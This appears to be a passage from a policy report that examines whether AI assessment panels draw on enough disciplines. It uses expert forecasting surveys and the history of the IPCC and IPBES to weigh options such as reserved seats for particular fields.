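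*Politics and Scientific Expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear risk, a much larger sample than Nordhaus's. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. The differences were statistically significant, but in a sample this large they could still have been small. With two groups of 500, a test will usually detect a gap of less than a fifth of a standard deviation, which most researchers would call small.

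Biologists know more than engineers about what radiation does to living things, and engineers know more about how to contain it. Either group's knowledge could explain the result, but the life scientists also saw greater environmental risks in general, which suggests a more cautious outlook and not just better information about radiation.

Politics might explain some of that outlook. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, proposed that some elite groups' fears about new technologies partly stand in for ideological criticism of American society. If people with certain political views are more likely to become biologists than engineers, a survey comparing the two fields will partly measure politics.

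*Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, a review of research on how people perceive risk, reaches the related conclusion that worldviews and values influence scientists' judgements, particularly at the limits of their expertise. Members of an AI panel are often at those limits, as when a machine learning specialist helps to approve a paragraph on wages or an economist helps to approve one on loss of control.

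### Economists and computer scientists on AI's progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people predict events, runs a panel that allows a similar comparison for AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents the panel's first three surveys, which began in June 2025. The 339 experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The questions included how much electricity AI will use, what share of taxi-style trips self-driving cars will provide, and whether AI will help to solve one of the famous Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

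Murphy and colleagues selected 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster or slower progress. They compared each of the six possible pairs of the four groups on every forecast, making 408 comparisons. Of these, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. They conclude that the groups "largely predict similar futures", contrary to the popular belief that economists are sceptical and company employees enthusiastic.

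The extra 12 are hard to interpret. If the comparisons were independent, 32 would be unusually high. But the same people answered many of the questions, and one question could produce several forecasts for different years, so one odd result could appear many times. There may be small real differences on a few questions.

Murphy and colleagues also warn that groups this small make differences harder to detect. A randomly chosen expert will predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time. If two groups of 70 people differed by that much, a standard test would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. A single comparison between economists and computer scientists is therefore weak evidence.

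The 408 comparisons are more informative taken together. If every pair of fields had differed as much as experts and the public do on every forecast, about 160 comparisons would have been significant instead of 32. Economists and computer scientists might still differ slightly, or differ a lot on one or two questions, but they can't be that far apart on all of them.

Individual experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave AI a better than 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter put the chance below 30%. An expert's field was a poor predictor of which group they were in.

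The Institute classified people by their current workplace, so the comparison is not purely between disciplines. A computer scientist who had moved to an AI company counted as industry. The policy group came from organisations as different as RAND, AI Now and the Future of Life Institute, and its members could have trained in almost any field. Grouping people this way might therefore have hidden a real difference between disciplines.

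The choice of questions limits the finding more seriously. The 68 forecasts covered capabilities, investment, adoption and overall impact, but not biological attacks, loss of human control or discrimination by automated systems. People who agree on how good AI will be at mathematics in 2030 may still disagree about how dangerous that will be.

In a later wave, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. The panel also forecast smaller disasters, losses from cybercrime and the decline of democracy in large economies. Comparing economists' and computer scientists' answers to those questions would test the complaint about the panels far more directly than comparing their answers about taxis.

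The first report also contained a mistake, on a question about three scenarios for AI in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critic's blog post, points out that the question asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each scenario, which is not the same as asking how probable each scenario is. Someone certain that AI will advance moderately might still expect a fifth of the panel to call the advance rapid. The critic also thought that even the slowest scenario assumed remarkable progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after the criticism. The scenario question was only one of 14 in the comparison of fields, so the error does not overturn the overall result.

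### Economists and AI specialists on the economy

A more demanding survey did find a gap. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

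The groups' best forecasts of annual economic growth in the United States hardly differed. For the five years to 2030, every group's median forecast was 2.4% or 2.5%. For the five years to 2050, economists expected 2.5% and AI specialists 3%.

Karger and colleagues then asked them to assume that AI would advance rapidly by 2030, with AI systems surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks and robots able to help in any home or factory. Asking everyone to make the same assumption about the technology helps to separate their views on AI from their views on the economy. The economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%.

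**Median forecasts for the United States in 2050 if AI advances rapidly by 2030**

| Outcome | Economists | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Unemployment | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 80% | 80% |
| Work hours that involve generative AI | 62% | 60% |

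The AI specialists' forecast of 5.3% annual growth would enlarge the economy by 29% in five years, compared with 19% at the economists' rate. The AI specialists also expect the typical household to earn less than the economists do, because a smaller share of output would go to workers. The two groups agree almost exactly on how much people will use AI and how concentrated wealth will become.

Critics who want more economists on the panels so that jobs get more attention might therefore be disappointed. Economists would probably write more about unemployment and understand the evidence better, but these forecasts suggest their warnings would be milder than those of AI specialists.

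The gap between the groups is also small compared with the uncertainty within them. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave an 80% chance that growth would be between 1% and 7%. The AI specialists' median of 5.3% is well inside that range. A careful report by either group would have to include most of the outcomes the other expected.

The groups were further apart on some policies than on most forecasts. A government job guarantee had the support of 14% of the economists and 35% of the AI specialists. More economists than specialists (56% compared with 35%) favoured a large public programme to speed up AI research and infrastructure. Retraining for displaced workers was popular with both groups. The panels don't recommend policies, so these preferences should matter less there than in a ministry, but they could still affect which evidence a member thinks is worth including.

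### What economists disagree about

At the launch of the Preliminary Report, Bengio said that economists disagree mainly because they expect different things from AI's future capabilities. Karger and colleagues had already tested this explanation and found little support for it.

They started from the economists' forecasts for 2030 and measured how widely the possible outcomes varied, including both disagreement between people and each person's own uncertainty. They then divided this variation, or variance, into four parts. For economic growth, the shares were:

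- 78.7% from each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI progress;
- 16.1% from disagreement between economists about growth at a given pace;
- 4.9% from each economist's uncertainty about the pace itself;
- 0.3% from disagreement between economists about the pace.

The last figure is tiny, but it would be larger than the 16.1% if Bengio were right. For the share of adults in the workforce in 2050, disagreement about the effects of AI accounts for 39.7% of the variance, and disagreement about its pace accounts for 0.2%.

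Economists disagree about the pace of progress, although this disagreement contributes only 0.3% of the variance. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Their disagreement adds little to the variance because they think pace will make little difference to growth for 2030. Their median growth forecast for that year is 2% with slow progress and 3.3% with rapid progress.

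The scenarios are also broad. One economist who assumes rapid progress might imagine AI that only just meets the description, while another imagines something far more powerful. Their different assumptions about AI would then look like a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think its effect was limited, because the written explanations suggested that people understood the scenarios in similar ways. They also discarded 11% to 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, because the answers were mathematically inconsistent.

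Even with these reservations, the result poses a problem for Bengio's view. If a computer scientist persuaded every economist that AI will advance quickly, the economists would probably still disagree about wages and growth. On those questions, economists have more to offer than people who build AI systems.

### Disagreement among AI researchers

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that people could lose control of advanced AI, while LeCun has dismissed such fears. All three work in the same discipline and have much the same technical knowledge, so their disagreement must have another cause.

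Less prominent researchers are divided too. Karger and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which 68% thought that good outcomes from AI as capable as humans were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

The same survey shows that the wording of a question can greatly change the forecast. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see how knowledge of AI could justify the 69-year difference.

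Different types of expert can give very similar forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, at some point before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. Here, that means AI that outperforms a top professional at almost all the work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a reasonable cost. Assuming that the panel does agree, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, a much wider range than the three-year gap between the two groups' medians.

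*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on the history of technological prediction, offers one reason why technical knowledge doesn't settle these disputes. It attributes the disagreement over AI's long-term future more to rules of thumb, metaphors and "folk theories" than to technical facts. Specialists have an obvious advantage in judging whether a new training method will keep working at larger scale, but not in deciding whether AI is more like electricity or a new species.

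If that is right, a panel with a good mix of fields could still miss much of the range of opinion on catastrophic risk. The attendees of a single machine learning conference might cover most of that range.

### Does discussion bring people together?

The members of a panel talk to one another for months, but this may not remove their initial differences. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics debated with about 80 superforecasters, and the Institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The debate did little to close the gap on AI, and at the end the AI specialists still thought a catastrophe much more likely than the superforecasters did.

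By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. Specialists and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, and both had done much better than educated members of the public. Murphy and colleagues note that the experts had expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters had, but both groups significantly underestimated it. These results give little evidence about who is right on catastrophes that might happen decades from now. Still, the shared mistake shows why panels can't treat agreement between two kinds of expert as proof that a forecast is correct.

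In a 2024 study, the Institute brought together people worried about an AI catastrophe and people sceptical of one. The two groups looked for events in the next few years that would change their minds, but neither moved far towards the other. The researchers formed the groups by opinion, so the study is better evidence of how persistent the disagreement is than of how disciplines differ. It also suggests that a mixed panel may not reach a common estimate through discussion.

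Evidence may narrow disagreement between experts and forecasters more than argument does. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that growth in AI's effective computing power, which includes better algorithms as well as more hardware, would speed up threefold. Their estimates moved closer together, to 20.5% and 18% respectively, when they were asked to imagine tests in which AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. High scores on day-long research tasks would not have changed their estimates much, because many respondents already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027. The two groups seem to agree about which test results would be alarming but disagree about whether to expect them.

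Experts and superforecasters have also moved closer together as real events unfolded. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which level 8 is a technology like electricity and level 9 is one like agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap from 0.36 to 0.17 points.

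New models are the most likely cause, but nobody tested this with an experiment. Both groups may still be underestimating AI progress. In the same survey, they forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated this length at 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

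People can also agree on how to measure a risk before they agree on its size. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which calls on a leading machine learning conference to build consensus, admits that there is "immense disagreement" among AI experts. It takes its example of progress from the Safety Report. Experts who disagree about how dangerous it is to publish a model's inner workings have largely accepted that the right measure is marginal risk, the extra danger compared with what people could do anyway. A panel that agrees on a measure gives governments useful information, even if its members' estimates remain far apart.

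### When only one member knows

Discussion can also fail when nobody disagrees, because the group never hears what one member knows. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked small groups of students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, most groups chose the candidate with the most good points. In other groups, Stasser and Titus gave some of that candidate's good points to only one member each. These groups still had all the facts between them, but most chose the wrong candidate.

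Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile, and probability explains part of it. If n people know a fact and each has a chance q of mentioning it, the chance that the group hears it is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With a q of 10%, chosen only for illustration, the group has a 96% chance of hearing a fact that all 31 computing members of the UN Panel know, but a 10% chance of hearing one that only the economist knows.

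Groups also tend to repeat what everyone already knows, because members can confirm a shared fact themselves but have to take a specialist's word for an unfamiliar one. If most of them arrive with the same opinion, they may settle the matter before the specialist's fact comes up.

The UN Panel differs from a group of students in ways that should help. Its members know that Leslie Teo is the economist, and Maria Ressa says they consulted him. They worked in writing over several weeks rather than in one conversation. The Preliminary Report's economics section is cautious, which suggests that it reflects at least some of what he knew.

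A lone specialist is more likely to lose influence over text that other people write, which may be why the executive summary garbled the figure on new kinds of jobs. A second economist, or one outside reviewer, might have caught the error. The experiments can't show how often a real panel overlooks something more important, because nobody has a record of the facts its members didn't share.

### Who answers the surveys

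Karger and colleagues asked 4,866 experts to spend hours on forecasts about AI, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. Of the 69 economists in the final sample, 67 came from lists of people who study AI, technological change or growth, and only two from a list of very prominent economists. Economists who work on pensions or trade might give quite different answers. But the UN asked for candidates with expertise in AI and related fields, so these respondents may resemble the economists a panel would recruit.

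Opinion also affects who takes part. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of their respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that has made AI catastrophe one of its main concerns, compared with 14% of the people they had invited. Their definition of ties was deliberately broad and included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Giving these respondents less weight did not meaningfully change the overall forecasts, but the comparisons between fields used unweighted answers. If people with such ties are more likely to respond in every field, the survey could make the fields look more alike than they are.

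*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists selection bias, framing and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Anchoring is the pull of a number that people have just seen, and it may have affected the Institute's panel. Before forecasting what share of work hours would involve generative AI in 2030, the panel's members saw a current figure of 2%, from a draft paper that later gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Because everyone saw the same number, it could have drawn economists and computer scientists towards the same answer.

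The two surveys are not independent of each other either. The Forecasting Research Institute was responsible for both, and several researchers worked on both. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much AI safety research and is now called Coefficient Giving, helped fund them. These links don't show that the results are biased, but a replication by a group of labour economists or sociologists would make the findings more convincing.

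Neither survey has a separate group for lawyers, sociologists, doctors, biologists or security specialists. Some of these people may be among the policy researchers, but the published comparisons don't report them separately. The evidence that disciplines largely agree about AI therefore covers only a few of the fields that critics want on the panels. Economists and computer scientists may well agree about self-driving cars, but a government can't infer from this whether a human rights lawyer would rank discrimination above cyberattacks.

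## What happened on climate and biodiversity panels

The UN Panel and the Safety Report are too new to show what happens over time when a panel's mix of disciplines changes, but two older bodies have longer records. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research for governments since 1988, and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) has done similar work on nature since 2012. Critics of both have complained that natural scientists, or natural scientists and economists, hold too many of the places, much like the complaint about AI panels.

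Both bodies have since published more on subjects that social scientists study. It is hard to credit new members with this change, because governments generally agreed on the subjects before anyone recruited the experts.

### Three working groups on climate

The IPCC publishes its main reports in rounds called assessments and divides the work among three groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II covers its effects on nature and society and how people can adapt, and Working Group III covers ways to limit warming (mitigation). Each group writes its own report before all three produce a shorter joint one, according to a case study from INGSA (2023), a network for people who give governments scientific advice.

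This structure reserves places for different fields without setting quotas. Few physicists who study clouds could write about carbon taxes, so the IPCC has to recruit most of Working Group III from other fields. But the structure doesn't determine who fills the places within each group. Working Group II's subject includes the effects of climate change on society, yet social scientists made up less than a third of its 64 coordinating lead authors, who run the chapters, in the Fifth Assessment of 2013 and 2014. That figure comes from *Embed the social sciences in climate policy* (2015) by David Victor, a political scientist who led a chapter for Working Group III.

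Separate groups can also keep disciplines apart. In *Physical and economic bias in climate change research*, Bjurström and Polk (2011) analysed the literature behind the Third Assessment of 2001. They found that the natural sciences, especially the Earth sciences, dominated the literature, and that economics dominated the social sciences. Research came together mainly across fields that were already close, while the Earth, biological and social sciences stayed largely separate.

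The separation could hide disagreements that governments need to know about, such as the one Nordhaus found between natural scientists and economists over the damage from warming. People who write separate reports have fewer chances to learn why they disagree.

### Economists and everyone else

By the Fifth Assessment, Working Group III had many social scientists, but most were economists. By Victor's count, economists made up nearly two-thirds of its 35 coordinating lead authors, and he was the only political scientist. About half of the social scientists in charge of chapters in Working Group II were also economists. On these figures, economists held roughly a third of the 99 senior posts in the two groups.

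Victor thought that the other social sciences could have answered questions the reports mostly avoided, such as how voters respond to information about climate policy, how to design an international agreement and whether climate stress will lead to wars. His complaint suggests that critics who ask for "more social scientists" on the AI panels are being too vague, because the UN could meet that demand by appointing ten economists and still have nobody who studies how institutions behave.

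Corbera and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, looked at the group's authors more widely. They found that economists, engineers, physicists and other natural scientists were central to the work, and that hardly anyone came from the humanities. American and British institutions had trained a dominant share of the authors, and co-authorship links were very uneven. An economist from Brazil and one from Britain who took the same doctoral courses may approach mitigation in much the same way, so a panel can become more international without gaining many new methods.

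These studies suggest that the IPCC neglected most of the social sciences. *A topography of climate change research* reaches almost the opposite conclusion by using a different benchmark. It maps the published research on climate change and compares it with the research in recent IPCC reports. By this measure, the reports over-represented the social sciences and under-represented technical knowledge about solutions, especially in agriculture and engineering.

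Both findings can be true because they use different benchmarks. Victor judges IPCC reports against what governments need to know, while the mapping study compares them with what researchers have written. Suppose, with invented numbers, that social scientists write 10% of all climate papers but 15% of those cited in an IPCC report. They are over-represented relative to the literature, but a minister who wants to know why carbon taxes fail in some countries may still find little about it in the report.

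The critics put some of the blame on researchers. Bjurström and Polk think the bias begins in the research community and that the IPCC reproduces it for policymakers. Victor calls the social sciences "equally culpable". He wrote that in 2015 no leading political science department had a tenured professor who worked mainly on climate change. He also thinks most social sciences are hard to summarise because their main debates are between rival schools. For example, some scholars of international law treat a treaty as a contract and would advise governments to write precise targets with ways to enforce them. Others think treaties work through social pressure and would advise a bold, simple goal.

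An assessment can't report research that nobody has done, so different authors would have solved only part of the problem. But authors have a lot of choice about which studies to include, and that choice has grown. The number of studies cited in IPCC reports was once equal to about 60% of the climate studies in a major database, but is now equal to about 20%. Because authors now leave out a larger share of the research, their training can have more effect on which studies they cite.

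### Later climate reports

The Sixth Assessment's report on mitigation, published in 2022, had a new chapter on demand, services and the social aspects of mitigation. It covered how people travel, eat and heat their homes, subjects that sociologists and psychologists study as well as economists. Critics had wanted such material for years.

Governments agreed on the report's outline before the IPCC chose the authors, so the new chapter doesn't show that new authors changed the report. Someone at the planning stage wanted the chapter, and the IPCC then needed people who could write it. Planners with different backgrounds may have helped persuade governments to accept it, but counting the report's authors couldn't show that.

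Much else changed over the same period. According to Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, the first assessment, in 1990, had around 100 authors, of whom fewer than 10% were women and fewer than 20% came from institutions in the global South. The Fifth Assessment had 829 authors and the Sixth had 721, from 90 countries, according to Carbon Brief's *The gender, nationality and institution of IPCC AR6 scientists*. Governments also wanted different things from the reports after they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 and had to work out how to meet their commitments under it. The literature grew greatly too. Any of these changes could have brought more social science into the reports.

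The official figures on authors don't help to separate the causes. When the IPCC announced the 278 experts for the Sixth Assessment's mitigation report, it gave the shares who were women (29%), came from developing countries and economies in transition (41%) and were new to the IPCC (47%). Carbon Brief counted nationality, gender and institution. Neither counted disciplines, so anyone tracking them from one assessment to the next has to classify hundreds of people by hand, with the same kinds of doubtful cases that arise in a panel of 40.

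As a rough measure, citation studies show that the physical sciences still supply most of the research in the IPCC's reports, but the reports have come to draw more on the social sciences and less on the life sciences. If space is limited, giving more of it to one discipline can leave less for another, and critics of the AI panels rarely say which subjects they would cut.

### The biodiversity platform's expert panel

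IPBES had the chance to learn from the IPCC. Its founders promised a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, and they wanted to draw on the knowledge of Indigenous peoples and local communities. The 25 members of its Multidisciplinary Expert Panel choose the authors of its reports and oversee the scientific work.

Montana and Borie (2015), in *IPBES and Biodiversity Expertise*, classified the panel's members by their most recent university training. The interim panel of 2013 had two social scientists and two economists. Its successor in 2015 had four social scientists and two economists, which Montana and Borie called a small improvement.

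The improvement didn't last. According to *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025), 24 of the 25 members in 2025 had a background in natural science, leaving one from another field. Its classification may differ slightly from Montana and Borie's, but that could hardly explain a fall from six to one.

**Members of the IPBES Multidisciplinary Expert Panel**

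| Year | Natural scientists | From other disciplines | Women | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 21 | 4 | 7 | Montana and Borie |
| 2015 | 19 | 6 | 9 | Montana and Borie |
| 2025 | 24 | 1 | 8 | Stott and colleagues |

The panel's membership may have changed since. Governments had until 30 September 2025 to nominate new members, according to *Scientific Excellence Sought in Nominations for IPBES Multidisciplinary Expert Panel* (2025), a notice from IAP, a network of science academies.

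The selection rules help to explain why the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel had so few disciplines. Only governments can nominate members, and each of the UN's five regions picks five. No region is responsible for the mix of the whole panel, so each can choose five natural scientists and assume that another region will cover other disciplines. In 2015, the two regional groups that include European countries each chose three members from outside the natural sciences, while Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean chose none.

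IPBES's external *Review of the effectiveness of the administrative and scientific functions* (2019) found the same problem throughout the organisation. It reports that the rules on regions and gender had often produced lists of nominees who were balanced geographically but "not well-rounded in terms of disciplines and relevant skills". The reviewers found gaps in expertise, notably in the social sciences, and warned that these could weaken IPBES's influence on policy. In 2025, Stott and colleagues made a wider range of disciplines on the expert panel one of their 11 priorities.

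The UN Panel's selectors had more freedom than those at IPBES, because people could apply directly and the Secretary-General proposed all 40 names as one list. He could have replaced a computer scientist from one region with an economist from another. The UN Panel's lack of economists and lawyers is therefore harder to blame on regional quotas.

### Who was nominated

Unlike the UN, IPBES has released data on the disciplines of people it turned down. *Engaging diverse experts in a global environmental assessment* (Timpte, Montana and colleagues, 2018) uses these data to compare nominees with the experts the panel selected to plan and write reports.

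In the second call for experts, in May 2014, natural scientists made up 84% of the nominees and 80% of the 153 people selected. Economists made up 7% of the nominees and 9% of those selected, and social scientists were 4% of both groups. Most of the selectors were natural scientists, but they didn't noticeably favour other natural scientists. They had few nominees from other disciplines to choose from. The same may be true of the UN Panel.

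The subject of the work seems to have made a larger difference. The first call, in January 2014, covered tasks such as a catalogue of policy tools and a plan for a report on how people value nature. Among the people selected whose field is known, 60% were natural scientists, 15% social scientists and 14% economists. The second call was for people to plan regional reports and a report on damaged land, and natural scientists took four-fifths of the places. Timpte and colleagues knew the field of only 44% of the people selected in the first call, so the exact gap between the two calls is uncertain.

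In 2016, IPBES adopted a formal procedure for filling gaps in expertise, partly because social scientists were hard to find. If the experts selected for a report lack a discipline, the expert panel can ask governments and other organisations for more names. This can correct a shortage that someone has noticed, but the expert panel still has to decide which skills a report needs.

### Subjects first, experts second

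Later IPBES reports moved well beyond ecology. A 2022 assessment covered the diverse values of nature, and one in 2024 covered "transformative change", meaning deep changes in how societies and economies work. Another deals with business and biodiversity. Assessing these subjects requires economists, sociologists, lawyers and philosophers at least as much as botanists.

There is no sign that this shift toward more social science in the reports came from having more social scientists on the expert panel. Governments asked for the report on values in December 2013, when 21 of the panel's 25 members were natural scientists, and IPBES recruited people to plan it the following month. By 2025, after the reports on values and transformative change had come out, the panel was less varied than it had been at the start, although its members serve limited terms, so the 2025 panel did not oversee all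 of that work.

IPBES brought in new disciplines at least partly because it took on new subjects. For the business report, it needed people who understood companies, and its call asked for experts on how different economic sectors, such as forestry and agriculture, affect and depend on nature. For a report on monitoring biodiversity, it sought experts in social science and economics as well as ecology and statistics, according to IAP.

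Something similar may have happened with the Safety Report, which dropped several subjects in 2026 and also changed its writers. The order is clearer on the climate and biodiversity panels because governments approve the outline before the main writing team starts work. Critics who want an AI panel to cover different risks might so achieve more by influencing the outline than by changing a few authors.

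Members' training may still have an effect, as may the training of the people who plan a report. The IPBES review of 2019 found that natural scientists had largely dominated the teams that planned IPBES reports, and it listed this among several likely limits on the reports' influence on policy. Another was that the reports contained too little about whether existing policies worked, as one would expect from planners who had never studied policies.

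Experts can also disagree about a subject after everyone agrees it belongs in the report. Montana and Borie give the example of "ecosystem services", the benefits that people get from nature. Some experts want to put a price on them, while others look for different ways to describe what nature means to people. Both would write under the same chapter heading, so a table of contents would not show the difference. Nobody has compared drafts of the same chapter by mixed and narrow teams, which would be a much better test than the history of either organisation.

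### Government approval

Governments approve the summaries of IPCC and IPBES reports line by line. They do not have this power over the UN Panel, so the climate and biodiversity panels' records are a poor guide to what social scientists could do on an AI panel.

Victor argues that the approval process is hardest on the social sciences. Governments can accept a global figure because it does not identify any particular country. They are more likely to object to a statement about which policies failed or which countries should pay. In April 2014, a few governments vetoed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by economic growth, because the graphs implied that some fast-growing countries should do more. According to Victor, authors learn to keep to the agreed scope and remove controversial material. He believes this fills the summary with bland statements that are no use for making policy.

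The 2019 review of IPBES also described the summaries as often too generic for governments to act on. Economists dominated the senior posts in the IPCC's mitigation group, while natural scientists dominated the planning of IPBES reports. Both bodies produced vague summaries despite their different mixes of experts, so government approval may be a more important cause of the vagueness than discipline. This is only a reasonable guess, because it rests on two cases.

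Nationality can also matter during approval. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, argue that ties between authors and governments of the same nationality can bias a report. They tested this on governments' comments on the draft summary of the IPCC's latest mitigation report. If they are right, adding a sociologist from a powerful country might change both the mix of disciplines on the team and that country's influence over the text.

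Governments have no vote on the UN Panel's findings, so its one economist could write about failed policies with less risk of a veto. The economist would still need the other members' agreement, and the General Assembly has told the Panel not to prescribe policy. But adding new disciplines might well change an AI report more than it changed the climate reports, where governments could remove what researchers from those disciplines had added.

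This freedom has a drawback. Participants in the latest review of IPBES valued line-by-line approval because it gave the summaries legitimacy and let governments question the authors directly. They also said the sessions were becoming more adversarial, with governments challenging some of the scientific findings, according to Stott and colleagues. Oweke reports that during the negotiations over the UN Panel, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide its administration, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

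### Time and numbers

Oweke estimates that an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years and an IPBES assessment about three. The UN Panel has to report every year. The longer cycles leave time for several rounds of review. Ecologists can object to a chapter written by economists, then check whether the authors have dealt with the objection. This review makes the authors' own disciplines less important.

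For its report on monitoring biodiversity, IPBES used a "fast-track" procedure with a single external review, which was open for nine weeks from November 2025, according to Oppla's *External review of the IPBES monitoring assessment now live* (2025). Stott and colleagues heard concerns about the tighter timetable and fewer chances for review, and they recommended that IPBES examine its fast-track procedures. The UN Panel's members wrote the whole Preliminary Report in about a month and a half, less than the nine weeks IPBES allowed for comments.

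An annual report may be reasonable for AI, because if the UN Panel took six years over its first full report, it would describe models that were no longer in use. But a panel that works quickly has to rely more on what its members already know, so the case for a wide mix of disciplines is stronger for the UN Panel than for the IPCC.

The older bodies also involve many more people than the AI assessments. IPBES's *The global assessment report on biodiversity and ecosystem services* (2019) was written by about 150 selected experts with help from 350 contributing authors, and drew on more than 15,000 publications. The UN Panel has 40 members, and the 2026 Safety Report had 33 writers besides its chair.

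The same percentage means fewer people on a smaller panel. Social scientists were only 4% of the people IPBES selected in its second call, but that was still about six people, who could check each other's work and divide up the subjects. A discipline with 5% of the Sixth Assessment's 721 authors would have had about 36. On the 40-member UN Panel, 4% is one or two people, which makes it more likely that one person's view passes for the view of a whole discipline.

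The same arithmetic limits what the UN Panel can achieve by changing its members. If it wanted at least three people from each discipline, its 40 seats would cover only 13 disciplines, and computer science would have no more seats than any other. The IPCC has never had to make such a choice, because it can add a chapter and recruit another dozen people.

The 25 members of the central IPBES panel choose and supervise more than a thousand experts, so a panel of natural scientists can still appoint economists to write about economics. The UN Panel's members write the text themselves, so a narrow mix of disciplines is a bigger problem for them. It is little reassurance that a narrow panel has survived at IPBES.

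### Who produces the research

Most of the research in the IPCC's reports comes from peer-reviewed journals, and governments and universities collect much of the data on temperatures, sea levels and emissions. Oil companies have interests in climate policy, but scientists can measure ocean temperatures without their permission.

AI companies control much more of the evidence that an AI panel needs. They decide who can examine their most advanced models before release and hold the records of how people use them. Industry also pays for much of the research. Oweke writes that this funding favours commercial uses at the expense of research on AI's effects on society.

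Adding social scientists would not solve this on its own. A sociologist could ask better questions about how chatbots affect lonely people, but might need a company's records to answer them. Applying the climate mapping study's method to the UN Panel would raise the same difficulty. It would compare the Panel's citations with the AI literature, and companies that build AI systems pay for much of that literature. The Panel's defenders could call it more than fair if it cited proportionally more social science than the literature contains, but a panel could match the literature exactly and still say too little about AI's effects on society.

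## Ways to change the mix, and what each would cost

Neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel has a rule that guarantees any discipline a place. The UN could write one. It could also leave the membership alone while the members bring in specialists to co-write chapters, check drafts or prepare background papers. Another option is to keep the present mix and publish how the members choose topics and settle disagreements. Some of these changes need a General Assembly vote, while the members could adopt others at their next meeting.

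### Seats reserved by field

A quota would work like the existing limit on nationality. The Secretary-General would still propose 40 names, but the list would have to include, for example, at least three economists and three lawyers.

Governments have shown that they can agree on rules for allocating panel seats. The draft resolution of 17 July (United Nations, 2025) allowed no more than two members with the same affiliation but set no limit on nationality. Before the UN General Assembly adopted the text six weeks later, negotiators added a limit of two members per nationality and a promise to give governments' nominees "due consideration".

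The wording on disciplines weakened during the same negotiations. According to *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), the first draft, of March 2025, proposed that the Secretary-General appoint a committee of 20 experts and consider "diverse multidisciplinary representation" when choosing them. The final selection criteria call only for "an interdisciplinary perspective", which a single person can have.

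The best argument for a quota on disciplines is that selectors tend to produce the kinds of balance the rules require. No country has more than two members on the UN Panel. At IPBES, the biodiversity body, rules on regions and gender produced lists that were balanced by region but not by discipline.

A quota would also start an argument about which fields deserve seats. Economists, lawyers and security experts are obvious candidates, but biologists, psychologists, historians and environmental scientists could also make a case. Giving each of those seven fields three seats would take up 21 of the 40. The coding rule would also matter more, because it would determine who gets a seat and not just how a researcher describes the Panel. If a computer scientist with a law degree applied as a lawyer, the UN would have to decide whether that counts.

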